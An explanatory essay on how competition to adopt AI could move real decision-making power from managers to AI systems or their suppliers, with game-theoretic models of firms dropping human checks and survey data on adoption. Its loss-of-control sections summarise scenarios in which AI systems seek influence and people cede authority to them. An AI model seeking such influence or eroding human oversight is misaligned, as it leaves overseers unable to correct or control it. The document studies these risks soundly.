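# Competitive pressure to adopt AI, and who holds real power as a result

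## What is the claim, and what does it mean to hold real power?

Firms, armies and governments adopt artificial intelligence (AI) partly because their rivals have done so. Competitive pressure is the loss of customers, money, security or influence that an organisation expects if it does not do what its rivals do. Some researchers think this pressure could lead organisations, often against their own preference, to let AI systems make more and more of the decisions that managers, officers and officials used to make. The people at the top would keep their posts, and perhaps grow richer, but have less and less say over what their organisations do.

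The claim is a chain of four steps:

1. AI gives the organisations that use it an advantage, such as lower costs or quicker decisions.
2. Their rivals have to match that advantage or lose ground.
3. To match it, they have to hand over decisions and not only tasks.
4. Those who hand over decisions keep their titles and resources but lose control.

An imaginary lender illustrates the steps. Its credit committee used to debate each business loan using a file that took a loan officer days to prepare. Then a competitor began answering applicants the same afternoon and took many of the best borrowers. So the lender bought an AI system that reads the accounts, estimates the risk and recommends whether to approve each loan. The committee still meets and its members still sign the decisions, but they always follow the system's recommendations.

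Adoption means starting to use AI in an organisation's work, regardless of who makes the decisions. The lender would have adopted AI even if the system had only summarised accounts for the committee to argue over. Delegation means letting an AI system make, or effectively settle, a decision that a person used to make, as the committee has done without ever voting to.

Any step in this chain can fail. The system may be no better than the loan officers at spotting bad loans, and no cheaper once somebody has checked its work, so rivals have nothing to match. The advantage may be real but matter little to borrowers, because they value a banker who knows their business. A regulator could also hold every lender to the same slow procedure, so that none loses by following it. Delegation may be unnecessary, since if most of the delay came from preparing the file, the lender can automate that and still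 have the committee debate the loan. And a committee that does delegate may still be in control, just as someone with a good accountant still controls their money. A study showing that AI doubles the output of loan officers would not show whether anyone had lost control of lending.

### Formal and real authority

The economics paper *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) makes precise the idea of keeping a title while losing control. It defines formal authority as the right to decide and real authority as effective control over decisions. In its examples, which all involve people, shareholders have limited control over the board, top executives may dominate the board, and those executives often rubber-stamp what the divisions propose.

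The two kinds of authority diverge when a subordinate knows much more than a superior. The superior can always reverse the subordinate's decision, but will hold back if the two want roughly the same things, because a poorly informed veto could easily lead to something worse. On this account, rubber-stamping is often sensible, which makes it hard to stop. Aghion and Tirole also listed conditions that shift real authority to subordinates, including overload and urgency. The lender's committee faces both because its members must get through more files in less time to match the competitor's same-day answers.

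The subordinate in that theory is a person with career interests, which an AI system need not have. But *Behavioural feasible set* (Park, 2026) applies the same reasoning to commercial AI. A system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority even while managers keep the formal sign-off.

A practical way to find out who has real authority is to ask who could change the outcome, what it would take, and how fast they could do it. Any member of the committee could block a single loan this afternoon with no more than an awkward conversation. But if the system had been turning down nearly every restaurant, the committee could change that only by noticing the pattern, finding someone able to judge whether it makes sense, and then going back to reading files by hand while the competitor keeps answering the same day. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists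 what reviewers need in cases like this: adequate information, competence, time, and a practical ability to refuse. The committee has the right to refuse but little else. The chief executive could replace the system, but that might take months and lose the lender some borrowers. The supplier could perhaps change it for every customer with one update.

None of this shows that the lender as a whole has lost control. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By that standard, a board that asks for sound loans and gets them is in control, even if nobody reads a file. They add that control is always relative to somebody and to some level, and that losing it at a lower level need not mean losing it higher up. The committee can lose control of individual loans while the board still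 decides how much risk the lender carries. The serious version of the claim requires that the board can no longer change its goals, or cannot tell whether the system is meeting them.

### Three shifts of power

If the committee has lost real authority, it matters who has gained it. Discussions of AI and power often conflate three different answers.

Power may move from workers and citizens to owners and rulers, even if AI does exactly what its owners ask. The lender no longer needs most of its loan officers, and people it does not employ cannot strike, work slowly or refuse to carry out a policy they think is unfair. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026), an analysis of how power moves among people, states, enterprises and AI, counts strikes, consumer choice and lawsuits among people's checks on companies. It also points to workplaces where algorithms give managers more control and make it harder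 for workers to contest it. Governments can gain power too, since AI extends surveillance and emergency powers can become permanent. 80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment* summarizes the argument by Jan Kulveit and co-authors that institutions will serve human interests less well as they rely less on human work.

Power may also move from the users of AI to its suppliers, in which case the lender's owners lose power too. Park uses the term "stacked delegation" for a committee leaving its judgement to a system whose limits an outside vendor has set. The vendor fixes the model's values in training, the lender writes the instructions and designs the workflow, and the staff ask the questions. Neither the lender nor its staff can undo the vendor's training. Park gave 20 two-option decisions to four models, including Meta's Llama before and after alignment training, which developers use to instil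 values such as safety and honesty. After that training, Llama was much less able to change its recommendation, even when the circumstances gave it a legitimate reason to.

Park also calculated how far a model must depart from its usual behavior before its answer changes. If *p* is the probability of its usual answer, the smallest departure that makes the two options equally likely is ½ ln(1 / (4*p*(1 − *p*))), in nats, a unit for the distance between two probability distributions. This is about 0.51 when the model gives its usual answer 90% of the time, 1.61 at 99% and 2.76 at 99.9%. Vendors' training limits how far the model can depart. A system that turns down restaurants 999 times in 1,000 may therefore amount to a fixed credit policy that nobody at the lender wrote and that rewording the instructions will not change.

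*The Authority Resolution Framework* (2026) reaches a related view using the sociologist Max Weber's distinction between the right to command and the likelihood of being obeyed. On this view, an AI agent with no ambition of its own is "a perfect instrument" for whoever controls its objective, permitted actions and data. Those people need not work for a supplier. If the lender's own engineers configure the agent, power moves to them but stays within the lender. Park's results do not cover organisations that run a model themselves and control its alignment.

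The most alarming possibility is that power moves from people to AI systems, so that neither the committee nor the owners nor the supplier could change the outcome without unacceptable losses. This could happen even if the systems don't seek influence, though Paul Christiano and Dan Hendrycks have both described how they might come to seek it. It wouldn't feel like a loss at first because, as 80,000 Hours points out, early adopters succeed, and their success draws in competitors. Chin and colleagues add that disruption alone can cause people to lose control, without any AI system gaining it.

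Evidence for one of these shifts can count against another. For example, if a supplier can rewrite the credit policy of a thousand lenders overnight, that means the supplier has a great deal of power and the AI system does not.

### Where the idea comes from

The mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), made part of the argument in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He warned that machines act so much faster than people that "our effective control of our machines may be nullified". The owner of an automated bottle factory, for example, might go bankrupt with a huge stock of unsold bottles before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener's example of real authority without formal authority was the clever Greek slave, who must often have dominated a duller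 Roman master. But Wiener did not argue that competition forces anyone to use such machines. Samuel Butler, whose predictions Wiener cited, had included competition in his novel *Erewhon* (1872). In a satirical treatise within the novel, machines "serve that they may rule", and anyone who neglects to improve them "is left behind in the race of competition".

Two works from 2025 link competitive pressure to the loss of real power. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper on national security, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe an "Erosion of Control" in which competitors outpace those who refuse to let AI guide their decisions, each gain in efficiency deepens the dependence, and people lose the skills they would need to take over again. In their account, AI replaces human managers although nobody means to surrender authority, because holding out brings an immediate economic penalty,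 and armies face the same logic. Yet they also advise states to adopt AI-enabled weapons, so they accept the pressure as well as describing it. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) starts with milder cases, those of students, artists and programmers who use AI because others do. Aguirre calls this pressured delegation and says it is not yet loss of control. That comes later, with a chief executive or a military commander whose rivals have far more capable AI. The system's advice is good "over and over again", until the human's part is to click "yes, go ahead". In a later paper, which Clark (2025) quotes in *Import AI 435*, Aguirre goes further and predicts that AI will increasingly absorb power instead of granting it. These are scenarios, not measurements, and Aguirre's depends on systems that match or exceed people across most mental work.

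### What AI agents can do in late 2026

An AI agent is a system that uses software tools to carry out multi-step tasks by itself. The best agents can now complete very large projects. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*, an engineer at the AI company Anthropic asked its model Claude Fable 5.2 to design a prototype operating system. Starting from an empty folder, the model coordinated more than 1,000 subordinate agents for eight days and produced a system that boots on a laptop. Agents are less consistent at ordinary office work. On AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 53.9%, and Fable 5.2 scored 51.4%.

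Newer models also give their users an edge over people with older ones. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, ran a pilot called *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), which randomly assigned participants to Anthropic's Fable 5 or its Opus 4.6 and asked them all to speed up a script for fine-tuning a model. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to get as far as the others got in eight. The pilot covered only one technical task, but if lending showed a similar gap, buying an AI system once would not relieve the pressure on a lender, which would have to keep up with each new model.

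AI models are weaker at judgement. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) finds that the abilities that matter for AI research are rising fast and becoming harder to measure. The gains are clearest in work that a computer can check, such as coding. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR had models design new evaluations and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, and that the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that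 AI manages much shorter tasks in real work than the well-known forecasts imply.

Aguirre's chief executive therefore has a better adviser than anyone can buy today, but the lender may not need one that good. Repayment shows clearly whether a loan was sound, but it can take years, and Newsroom America notes that the training method behind the gains in coding is harder to apply where success is slow to confirm. Lenders can see differences in speed and cost immediately, so rivals could feel obliged to copy the system long before anyone knows whether it makes good loans.

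## Why would firms automate and delegate more than they would jointly choose?

If every lender copies a rival's AI system before anyone knows whether it makes good loans, the whole industry may end up worse off. Managers might copy it even if they foresee this. This could happen in three ways, which people often confuse because in all of them firms end up using more AI than they would have agreed on.

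A firm that replaces workers with AI keeps the savings, but its rivals bear most of the cost when those workers spend less. Economists call such a cost an externality. A firm that stops checking its AI system's decisions can take customers from firms that still check theirs, which pushes the others to stop too. If firms that delegate more also grow faster, they will come to dominate the market through selection, even if no firm ever changes its policy.

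### The layoff trap

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models the externality mathematically. The model covers jobs and consumer demand but leaves out who makes a firm's decisions, and a firm could automate most of its tasks while its managers still decide everything important. The model is relevant to control only indirectly, because it shows how firms can all make a choice that they know will cost them money.

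In the model, *N* identical firms sell the same product. For each of its tasks, a firm can either pay a person the wage *w* or run an AI system at cost *c*, so automating a task saves *s* = *w* − *c*. Firms automate the easiest tasks first. Fitting AI into each further task costs more, and the friction *k* measures how steeply that cost rises.

Workers are also customers, and spend a fraction λ of their income on the firms' product. A worker who loses a job to AI recovers a fraction η of the old wage, through a new job or benefits, and loses the rest. Each automated task therefore takes this much out of the firms' combined revenue:

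*l* = λ(1 − η)*w*

The firms split revenue equally, so the firm that automated the task loses only *l*/*N*, and its rivals lose the rest. Once a firm has automated a share *a* of its tasks, automating slightly more brings it *s* − *l*/*N* − *ka* per task. It stops when that gain reaches zero, which gives

chosen rate = (*s* − *l*/*N*)/*k*

If the firms could decide together, they would count the whole of *l*, because all of it lands on one or another of them. Their joint profit is highest at

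joint rate = (*s* − *l*)/*k*

The gap between the two rates is *l*(1 − 1/*N*)/*k*, as long as both lie between 0 and 100%. It grows with the number of firms, because each firm bears a smaller share of the damage it does. A monopolist bears all the damage, so the gap is zero.

Suppose the wage is 1, AI costs 0.3 per task, workers spend half their income on the product, displaced workers recover 30% of their wages, and *k* is 1. Then *s* is 0.7 and *l* is 0.35. Five competing firms would each bear 0.07 of that 0.35 loss and automate 63% of their tasks, though 35% would maximise their joint profit. Automation would add about 6.1% of the original wage bill to profits at the 35% rate, but only 2.2% at 63%. With a very large number of firms, the rate rises to 70% and the profit gain is zero, because lost sales and integration costs offset the whole saving.

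The joint rate of 35% is best for owners but not for workers, whose total income falls by about a quarter at that rate and by 44% at 63%.

Firms would automate this much even if all five understood the model perfectly. Suppose one holds back to 35% while the rest stay at 63%. It gives up profit worth about 3.9% of its wage bill. Its four rivals gain about 2% each, or 7.8% between them, because its workers still have wages to spend, so the industry's total profit rises. The firm would lose the same amount by holding back if its rivals did too, since their choices do not affect how much it gains from automating another task. Automating 63% is therefore a dominant strategy, meaning the best choice whatever the others do, and every firm would have a reason to break a promise to stop at 35%.

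In the basic model, a firm would automate 63% of its tasks even if its rivals automated nothing. Fear of falling behind therefore plays no part, and the paper's term "arms race" doesn't quite fit. That fear does play a part in an extension of the model where AI produces more per task than a person does. Each firm then expects to outproduce its rivals and take some of their sales, but they all expand together and the gains cancel out. If AI produced 20% more per task, and each firm started with revenue of 1.2 per task, the five firms would automate about 76% of their tasks, while the rate they would jointly choose would still be 35%.

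Fear can also push firms to invest in technology they doubt. John Ganz, writing about the paper in the newsletter Unpopular Front, connects it to the economist James Crotty's idea of "competitively coerced investment". A company may think a new technology is overhyped or too expensive and still buy it, because not investing seems riskier while rivals spend billions. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas assume that AI saves each firm money, whereas Crotty's idea applies even if firms only worry that it might.

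### Does cheaper AI widen the gap?

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill fell about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. The cost of scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents less than 18 months later. Costs fall fastest just after a model first reaches a given level, at about 75-fold a year, and the rate slows to 4.7-fold two years later. Estimates vary with the test. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites a study in which the cost of solving problems fell about 25-fold a year on one mathematics benchmark and 3-fold on another.

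Tsoukalas, in HRD's *How does the 'AI layoff trap' hurt your business?*, says that the pull to keep cutting jobs "only grows stronger as AI gets cheaper and more capable". That is right about the pull, but cheaper AI also raises the amount of automation that would be best for the firms jointly. With the same five firms and everything except the cost of AI held fixed, the model gives these rates:

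| Cost of AI per task (wage = 1) | Rate the firms choose | Rate that maximises joint profit | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0% | 0% | none |
| 0.80 | 13% | 0% | 13 points |
| 0.65 | 28% | 0% | 28 points |
| 0.30 | 63% | 35% | 28 points |
| 0 | 93% | 65% | 28 points |

Cheaper AI widens the gap between the automation rate firms choose and the rate they would jointly choose, but only until the saving on a task equals the demand lost by automating it. Here that happens when AI costs 0.65, and below that cost the two rates rise together. Lower costs also lead firms in more markets to automate too much. When AI costs 0.9, a market with three firms does not automate at all, because each firm's share of the lost demand would exceed its saving, but a market with five does.

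The paper's starkest result also depends on AI being fairly expensive. If there is no friction and automating a task saves less than the demand it destroys, the firms face a prisoner's dilemma in which they all automate everything, though all would have been better off if none had. In the example, that requires AI to cost more than 0.65. With cheaper AI and no friction, the owners would jointly choose full automation, and only the workers lose. So a 13-fold annual fall in costs would make layoffs more attractive, but it would also move the industry out of the case where owners most regret them.

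A business's costs will probably not fall nearly that fast. Roodman and Bye warn that benchmarks are an imperfect guide to what AI costs in the market, and a firm also has to prepare its data and train its staff. Joseph Fuller of Harvard Business School says in the Harvard Gazette's *Why AI hasn’t triggered mass layoffs — yet* (2026) that only about a third of firms' AI experiments succeed.

### Do the assumptions hold?

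In the model, owners spend none of their profits on the firms' product, although each wage a firm saves becomes someone's profit. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas relax this assumption in an extension. If owners spent half their profits on the product, the five firms would automate 58% of their tasks instead of 63%, and the rate they would jointly choose would stay at 35%.

It is harder to say what happens to money that owners spend on other things. This question came up in February 2026, when a widely read memo by Citrini Research predicted that AI would cause an economic crisis. According to Fortune (2026), the memo used the term "Ghost GDP" for output that benefits the owners of computing power but never circulates among ordinary consumers. Finviz reports that Gerard MacDonell of Front Harbor Macro Research objected that production generates income and that whoever receives it is likely to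 spend it.

MacDonell's objection was to Citrini, but it also applies to the layoff trap. The model has only one market, so money that owners spend on data centres or holiday homes drops out of the model, whereas in a real economy it is another firm's revenue. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue that having one market makes their estimate conservative, because layoffs in one industry reduce spending in all the others. But owners' spending spreads across industries too. Some firms would lose customers and others would gain them, and total demand would fall only if owners saved much of their profit and nobody borrowed it to invest.

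Lower prices also enter the model only as a loss. In its basic form, firms always produce the same amount, so when spending falls they sell the same goods for less. Their profits shrink, but the model leaves out the benefit to people who still have an income and now pay less.

The gap in the example depends most on how much of their income displaced workers recover. If they recovered 80% of their wages instead of 30%, five firms would automate 68% of tasks when 60% was jointly best, a gap of 8 percentage points. At full recovery the gap disappears, and if displaced workers moved to better-paid jobs, firms would automate too little. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite research on earlier layoffs in which workers suffered large and lasting losses of earnings. That makes full recovery unlikely, but it does not show that recovery is as low as 30%.

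Job losses have not yet reached the scale that would make the trap serious. US unemployment was about 4.1% in September 2026, according to the Harvard Gazette. Doug Elmendorf, an economist and former director of the Congressional Budget Office, told the Gazette that significant job losses are very likely over the coming decades, but that most people who lose jobs will find new work. He also thinks we can tell very little about the next five to fifteen years from what has happened so far. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) found economists quite sceptical of mass joblessness, and noted that demand for software engineers was booming even as AI got better at writing code.

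The layoffs that motivated the paper are open to other explanations. The paper opens with the payments company Block, which cut nearly half its staff in February 2026 and credited AI. Robert Brunner, in Gies College of Business' *The Economics of AI Anxiety* (2026), argues that companies such as Block overhired during the pandemic and that AI gave them cover to correct the mistake. The paper also reports that technology companies laid off more than 100,000 workers in 2025 and cited AI as a main reason in more than half the cases. If Brunner is right, though, a company's stated reason is weak evidence of what caused its layoffs. The clearest sign of the trap would be profits falling during mass layoffs, but Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas accept that displacement has not been large or fast enough to cause this. According to NDTV's *AI Layoff Trap*, Tsoukalas has also said that the research is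 not a prediction of economic collapse.

The basic model holds wages fixed, but in reality they might fall as displaced workers look for jobs, which would make people cheaper to keep. At a wage of 0.8, the five firms would automate 44% of tasks when 22% was jointly best, so the gap would narrow from 28 points to 22. It would close only if wages fell almost to the cost of AI, and by then the workers who had kept their jobs would be poor. Automation would be limited more strongly if taking people out of a process reduced what the AI could produce, a possibility the paper discusses but does not model. Firms would then stop automating sooner.

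The mechanism is therefore sound, but the size of its effect is very uncertain. It depends on many displaced workers going without a comparable income for a long time, and on owners not spending enough to make up for what those workers no longer spend. The paper's remedy is a tax on each automated task, which Ganz finds too weak for a problem this deep.

### A race to drop human checks

A lender could lay off half its staff and still have its credit committee argue over every loan. It could also keep everyone and let the AI system settle the loans. To see why competition might push it towards letting the system decide, take two lenders that both use AI to assess loans and both pay people to review the recommendations. The profits in this table are invented, in millions a year, with lender A's first:

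| | B keeps its checks | B drops its checks |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps its checks** | 10, 10 | 5, 12 |
| **A drops its checks** | 12, 5 | 8, 8 |

If only one of two lenders drops its checks, it can answer faster and charge less, so it takes many of the other's borrowers. If both drop them, neither wins borrowers from the other, and both make bad loans that a reviewer would have caught.

Lender A earns more by dropping its checks, whatever lender B does. If B keeps its checks, A earns 12 by dropping its own and 10 by keeping them. If B drops its checks, A earns 8 by dropping its own and 5 by keeping them. B also earns more by dropping its checks whatever A does, so both drop them and each earns 8, when each would have earned 10 if both had kept them.

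The criticisms of the layoff trap don't apply to this argument, because it doesn't require anyone to lose a job and it holds even if the lenders' owners spend all their profits locally. The harm reaches the rival through borrowers who switch. But the result depends on the numbers in the table, especially how much a lender loses by being the only one to keep its checks.

Liability for harm could reverse this outcome. Suppose the law makes any lender without human checks pay for the harm its system does, at an average cost of 5 a year. If its rival keeps the checks, a lender now earns 10 by keeping its own and 7 by dropping them. If its rival drops them, the lender earns 5 by keeping its own and 3 by dropping them. Both lenders therefore keep the checks, and neither has to pay for harm.

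A weaker rule might not be enough to make lenders keep their checks. If courts enforced the same liability only half the time, its expected cost would be 2.5, and each lender would do best by matching what it expected its rival to do. If the rival kept its checks, a lender would get 10 by keeping its own and 9.5 by dropping them. If the rival dropped its checks, the lender would get 5 by keeping its own and 5.5 by dropping them. A credible joint commitment could then be enough for both to keep their checks, because neither would gain by breaking it, as each would have in the original game. The expected cost of dropping checks must exceed 3 before a lender does better to keep them whatever its rival does.

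Real lenders also compete for years, and each could threaten to drop its checks for good if the other did. With the original profits, a lender that cheated would gain 2 in the first year and lose 2 in every later one. The threat would work as long as both lenders valued next year's profit at least half as much as this year's. But a lender can't punish cheating it doesn't notice, and it can't tell from outside whether its rival's committee reads every file or signs whatever the system recommends. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas see the same obstacle to agreements on layoffs, since firms cannot observe or verify how much their rivals have automated.

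Cheaper AI has a clearer effect on human checks than on the layoff gap. Suppose an AI loan assessment costs $3 and a human review costs $10. A lender that skips the review cuts its cost per loan from $13 to $3. If the price of AI falls 13-fold, the assessment costs 23 cents, and skipping the review cuts the total from $10.23 to 23 cents. The saving is still $10, but the review now makes up nearly all of the cost, so a lender that skips it could assess each loan for about a fortieth of what its rival spends.

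As AI becomes more reliable, it also becomes prohibitively expensive to give people an incentive to oversee it effectively, according to a 2025 paper by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon that Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite. When mistakes fall from one file in ten to one in a thousand, a reviewer has less reason to read carefully, because they can skim every file and almost never get caught.

### Selection without a decision

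In both the layoff trap and the race to drop checks, managers compare profits and choose, but selection can work without any such choice. Suppose no firm in a market ever changes its policy. Cautious firms, which keep their human checks, have 90% of the business and grow 2% a year, while firms that let AI decide have the other 10% and grow 10% a year.

If cautious firms' business grows 2% a year and delegating firms' business grows 10%, the cautious firms' share falls from 90% to 81% after ten years, 67% after twenty and 48% after thirty. If the delegating firms grew 20% a year instead, the cautious firms would lose their majority within fourteen years.

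After growing 2% a year for thirty years, the cautious firms are 81% larger, and their managers could reasonably think their policy had served them well. Yet AI now makes most of the market's decisions. Asking managers whether they felt pressure to delegate would not have revealed this change.

Selection and the race often occur together, as in the "Erosion of Control" that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe. The distinction matters for remedies. Persuading managers to be careful can help in a race if each mainly needs to know that the others will be careful too, but it does nothing about selection unless it also changes which firms grow.

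However, selection favours delegating firms only if their growth advantage lasts, and unchecked decisions may occasionally cause very large losses. Suppose the delegating firms grow 10% a year for nine years, then lose half their business in the tenth when a flaw in their systems comes to light. Over the decade they grow 18% and the cautious firms grow 22%, so selection favours caution. But for the first nine years the delegating firms look better run, and a cautious firm whose investors lose patience in year eight never benefits from its caution.

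### When firms have no reason to go too far

All of these pressures weaken when there is little competition. A monopolist bears the whole loss of demand from its own layoffs, has no rival to undercut it, and cannot lose its market to faster-growing firms. It may still use a lot of AI and drop human checks because doing so is profitable. In the layoff example, a monopolist would automate 35% of its tasks for this reason.

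Customers who pay for human judgement can also change the result. If borrowers valued a human review enough to add 4 to the profit of any lender that offered one, each lender in the two-lender game would do better to keep its checks whatever its rival did. It would earn 14 instead of 12 against a careful rival, and 9 instead of 8 against a careless one. Cautious firms might then grow faster too. Layoffs are harder to prevent this way, because customers in the five-firm example would have to pay an extra 0.63 for each task a person performed, nearly two thirds of the wage, before the firms stopped automating altogether.

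Human checks may also pay for themselves. The management scholar Peter Cappelli points out in Fortune (2026) that some simple office jobs have to be done right every time, and language models still need monitoring when they take over parts of more complicated jobs. If a review costs $10 per loan and catches a $5,000 mistake once in every 200 loans, it prevents an average of $25 in losses per loan, so a lender that drops it loses money. Competition then favors keeping the review, though it doesn't protect jobs in the rest of the firm.

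That protection weakens as AI improves. Once the system makes a $5,000 mistake in fewer than one loan in 500, the review costs more than it saves. The lender also counts only the mistakes that cost it money. A bad loan eventually shows up in its accounts, but the wrongful rejection of a sound restaurant does not.

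## Do firms that adopt AI pull ahead of those that do not?

Competition can force a firm to adopt AI only if refusing puts it at a disadvantage. The imaginary lender loses borrowers without AI because the example assumes that AI is faster. Surveys and company accounts suggest that real firms also gain an advantage from adopting AI, but it is small and goes mostly to larger firms and the technology sector.

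### How many firms use AI

Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau asks businesses whether they have used AI in any of their business functions in the last two weeks. The share answering yes rose from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 25.0% at the start of November 2026, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a compilation of the results by the consultant Kent Applied. The Bureau replaced "AI" with "Super Intelligence or SI" in the question in October because of an executive order, but the answers barely changed.

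An earlier change of wording matters more because it means older US figures cannot be compared with current ones. Until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked only about AI used in "producing goods or services", which leaves out a marketing department that writes its emails with a chatbot. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, shows the share of the largest firms that use AI jumping from about 12% to about 30% when the wording changed.

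Official figures elsewhere are of the same order. Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, found that 20% of firms with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, up from 13.5% a year earlier, according to Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus firms slow to adopt AI despite steady improvement* (2025). Across the mostly rich countries of the OECD, OECD (2026) figures show use more than doubling in two years, from 8.7% to 20.2%. In the UK, the ONS, the national statistics office, put it at 35% of firms with ten or more employees in June 2026. Larger firms use AI more everywhere:

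| Place and date | Source | All firms surveyed | Smallest firms | Largest firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, October 2026 | Kent Applied, Willison | 24.6% | 23.3% (1–4 staff) | 40.7% (250 or more) |
| UK, June 2026 | ONS | 35% (10 or more staff) | 28% (0–9 staff) | 49% (250 or more) |
| OECD countries, 2025 | OECD | 20.2% | 17.4% (small) | 52.0% (large) |

Whether small firms are catching up depends on how the gap is measured. ICSB's *SME AI adoption gap widens* reports that between 2023 and 2025, AI use in OECD countries rose from 7% to 17.5% among small firms and from 30.4% to 52.1% among large firms. The gap grew by 11 percentage points, but large firms were about three times as likely as small firms to use AI in 2025, down from about four times in 2023.

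Surveys of executives give much higher numbers. In *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), 69% of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia said their firms used AI. The US figure was 78%, according to NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI*, when the Census Bureau's was about 18%. The ONS attributes such differences partly to what the surveys measure. Some count direct use in particular business functions, while others record whether executives say their firm uses any AI at all. Counting each firm in proportion to its workforce also makes a difference, raising the Census figure from 18% to 32%, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026).

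### Having a licence is not delegating

Most of this use is shallow. For that paper, Bonney, Breaux and colleagues analysed about 117,000 replies to the Census survey, from roughly a tenth of the businesses contacted. About 57% of the firms using AI used it in three or fewer business functions, and 66% used it only to help people with tasks. Among those that had replaced any tasks with AI, 71% had replaced only a small number.

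*Innovation without borders?*, by Baumann, Cullen and colleagues, found that 32% of euro area firms used AI very infrequently, 29% moderately and only 9% significantly. The other 30% did not use it. In the UK, only 10% of the firms using AI told the ONS that they used it extensively.

Agents are rarer than chatbots, at least in small firms. Goldman Sachs surveyed 2,473 graduates of its training programme for small businesses in August 2026. The Tribune's *AI adoption rises sharply among US small businesses* (2026) reports that 86% of those using AI relied on standalone chatbots and 18% used agents. These owners chose to take a business course, so they are probably keener on new tools than most small-business owners.

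But a firm can delegate decisions to AI without using agents. In the same survey, the share of AI users who used it for financial analysis and business planning rose from 18% in 2024 to 42% in 2026, and 74% had no formal policy for employees' use of it, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026). An owner who asks a free chatbot whether to open a second shop, and always does what it suggests, has delegated more than a company whose agents only book meeting rooms. Counts of licences and agents don't measure this kind of delegation, so they are a poor guide to who is making decisions.

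### Do firms adopt AI because their rivals do?

Companies that sell AI have an interest in saying that firms that adopt it pull ahead. ITPro's *Microsoft says fear of falling behind is driving an AI arms race* describes a survey of 1,000 senior UK decision-makers that the polling company Censuswide ran for Microsoft in January 2026. Almost a quarter said they worried that competitors were adopting AI faster, which is weak evidence of an arms race because about three quarters did not. The survey also found that 62% had deployed agents, a figure that calls for caution because Microsoft sells AI.

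Experiments are more informative because they change what firms believe about their rivals and then measure what the firms plan to do. Baumann and colleagues ran one at the end of 2025 with 3,316 firms in twelve euro area countries. They asked each firm what percentage of firms "in the same sector and of a similar size" had invested in AI by June 2025, both in its own country and in Germany, France and Italy. They told a randomly chosen half the true figures, then asked every firm how much of its investment over the next year would go to AI.

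Firms that saw the figures planned to spend 10.1% of their investment on AI, against 8.3% for the rest. Each percentage-point increase in the share of domestic competitors that a firm expected to invest in AI raised the share of investment it planned to spend on AI by about 0.57 points, while beliefs about foreign firms had no clear effect.

A manager who copies a rival may fear losing customers, but may also think the rival has probably found something useful. The second motive involves no competitive pressure. Baumann and colleagues found a stronger response in less concentrated markets, where firms have more rivals to fear, which suggests that fear plays some part. In a similar experiment, reported in *The Innovation Race* (2025), Cullen, Faia and colleagues gave about 3,000 Italian firms the same kind of information, which raised plans to adopt robots by 6.7 percentage points. If anything,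 this effect was larger in concentrated markets, the reverse of what Baumann and colleagues found. The information had no significant effect on plans to adopt AI, though the sample was too small to rule out a modest one.

Both of those experiments measured intentions. Menkhoff (2025), in *Belief Updating and AI Adoption*, followed German firms for a year and found that information increased actual adoption in firms where the respondent had a lot of authority over decisions. But some of that information was about AI's productivity gains, so we can't attribute the whole increase to rivalry.

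Rivals' behaviour therefore has a modest effect on adoption. That effect could grow even if the technology did not improve, because many managers do not yet know how much their rivals are already spending on AI. The euro area firms underestimated their domestic competitors' AI investment by 14 percentage points on average.

### Comparing adopters with non-adopters

In simple comparisons, firms that use AI do better than those that do not. In PYMNTS's *New Data Shows Small Businesses Use AI to Grow Without Hiring*, 68% of the small businesses that used AI frequently had increased their revenue in 2025, compared with 37% of those that rarely or never used it. PYMNTS warns that this does not show that AI caused the growth. A growing business has more money and staff to spare for trying AI. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026), a study of business use of ChatGPT, finds that the earliest adopters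 among US public companies were larger and more highly valued than average. Such firms might well have outperformed the others without AI.

Selection can also make AI look less useful than it is. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) found that large US companies with deeper AI adoption did not consistently have higher revenue per employee between 2016 and 2025. One explanation it offers is that, outside technology, firms with less productive workers may find AI more attractive. If so, adopters could be benefiting from AI and still have no higher revenue per employee than other firms.

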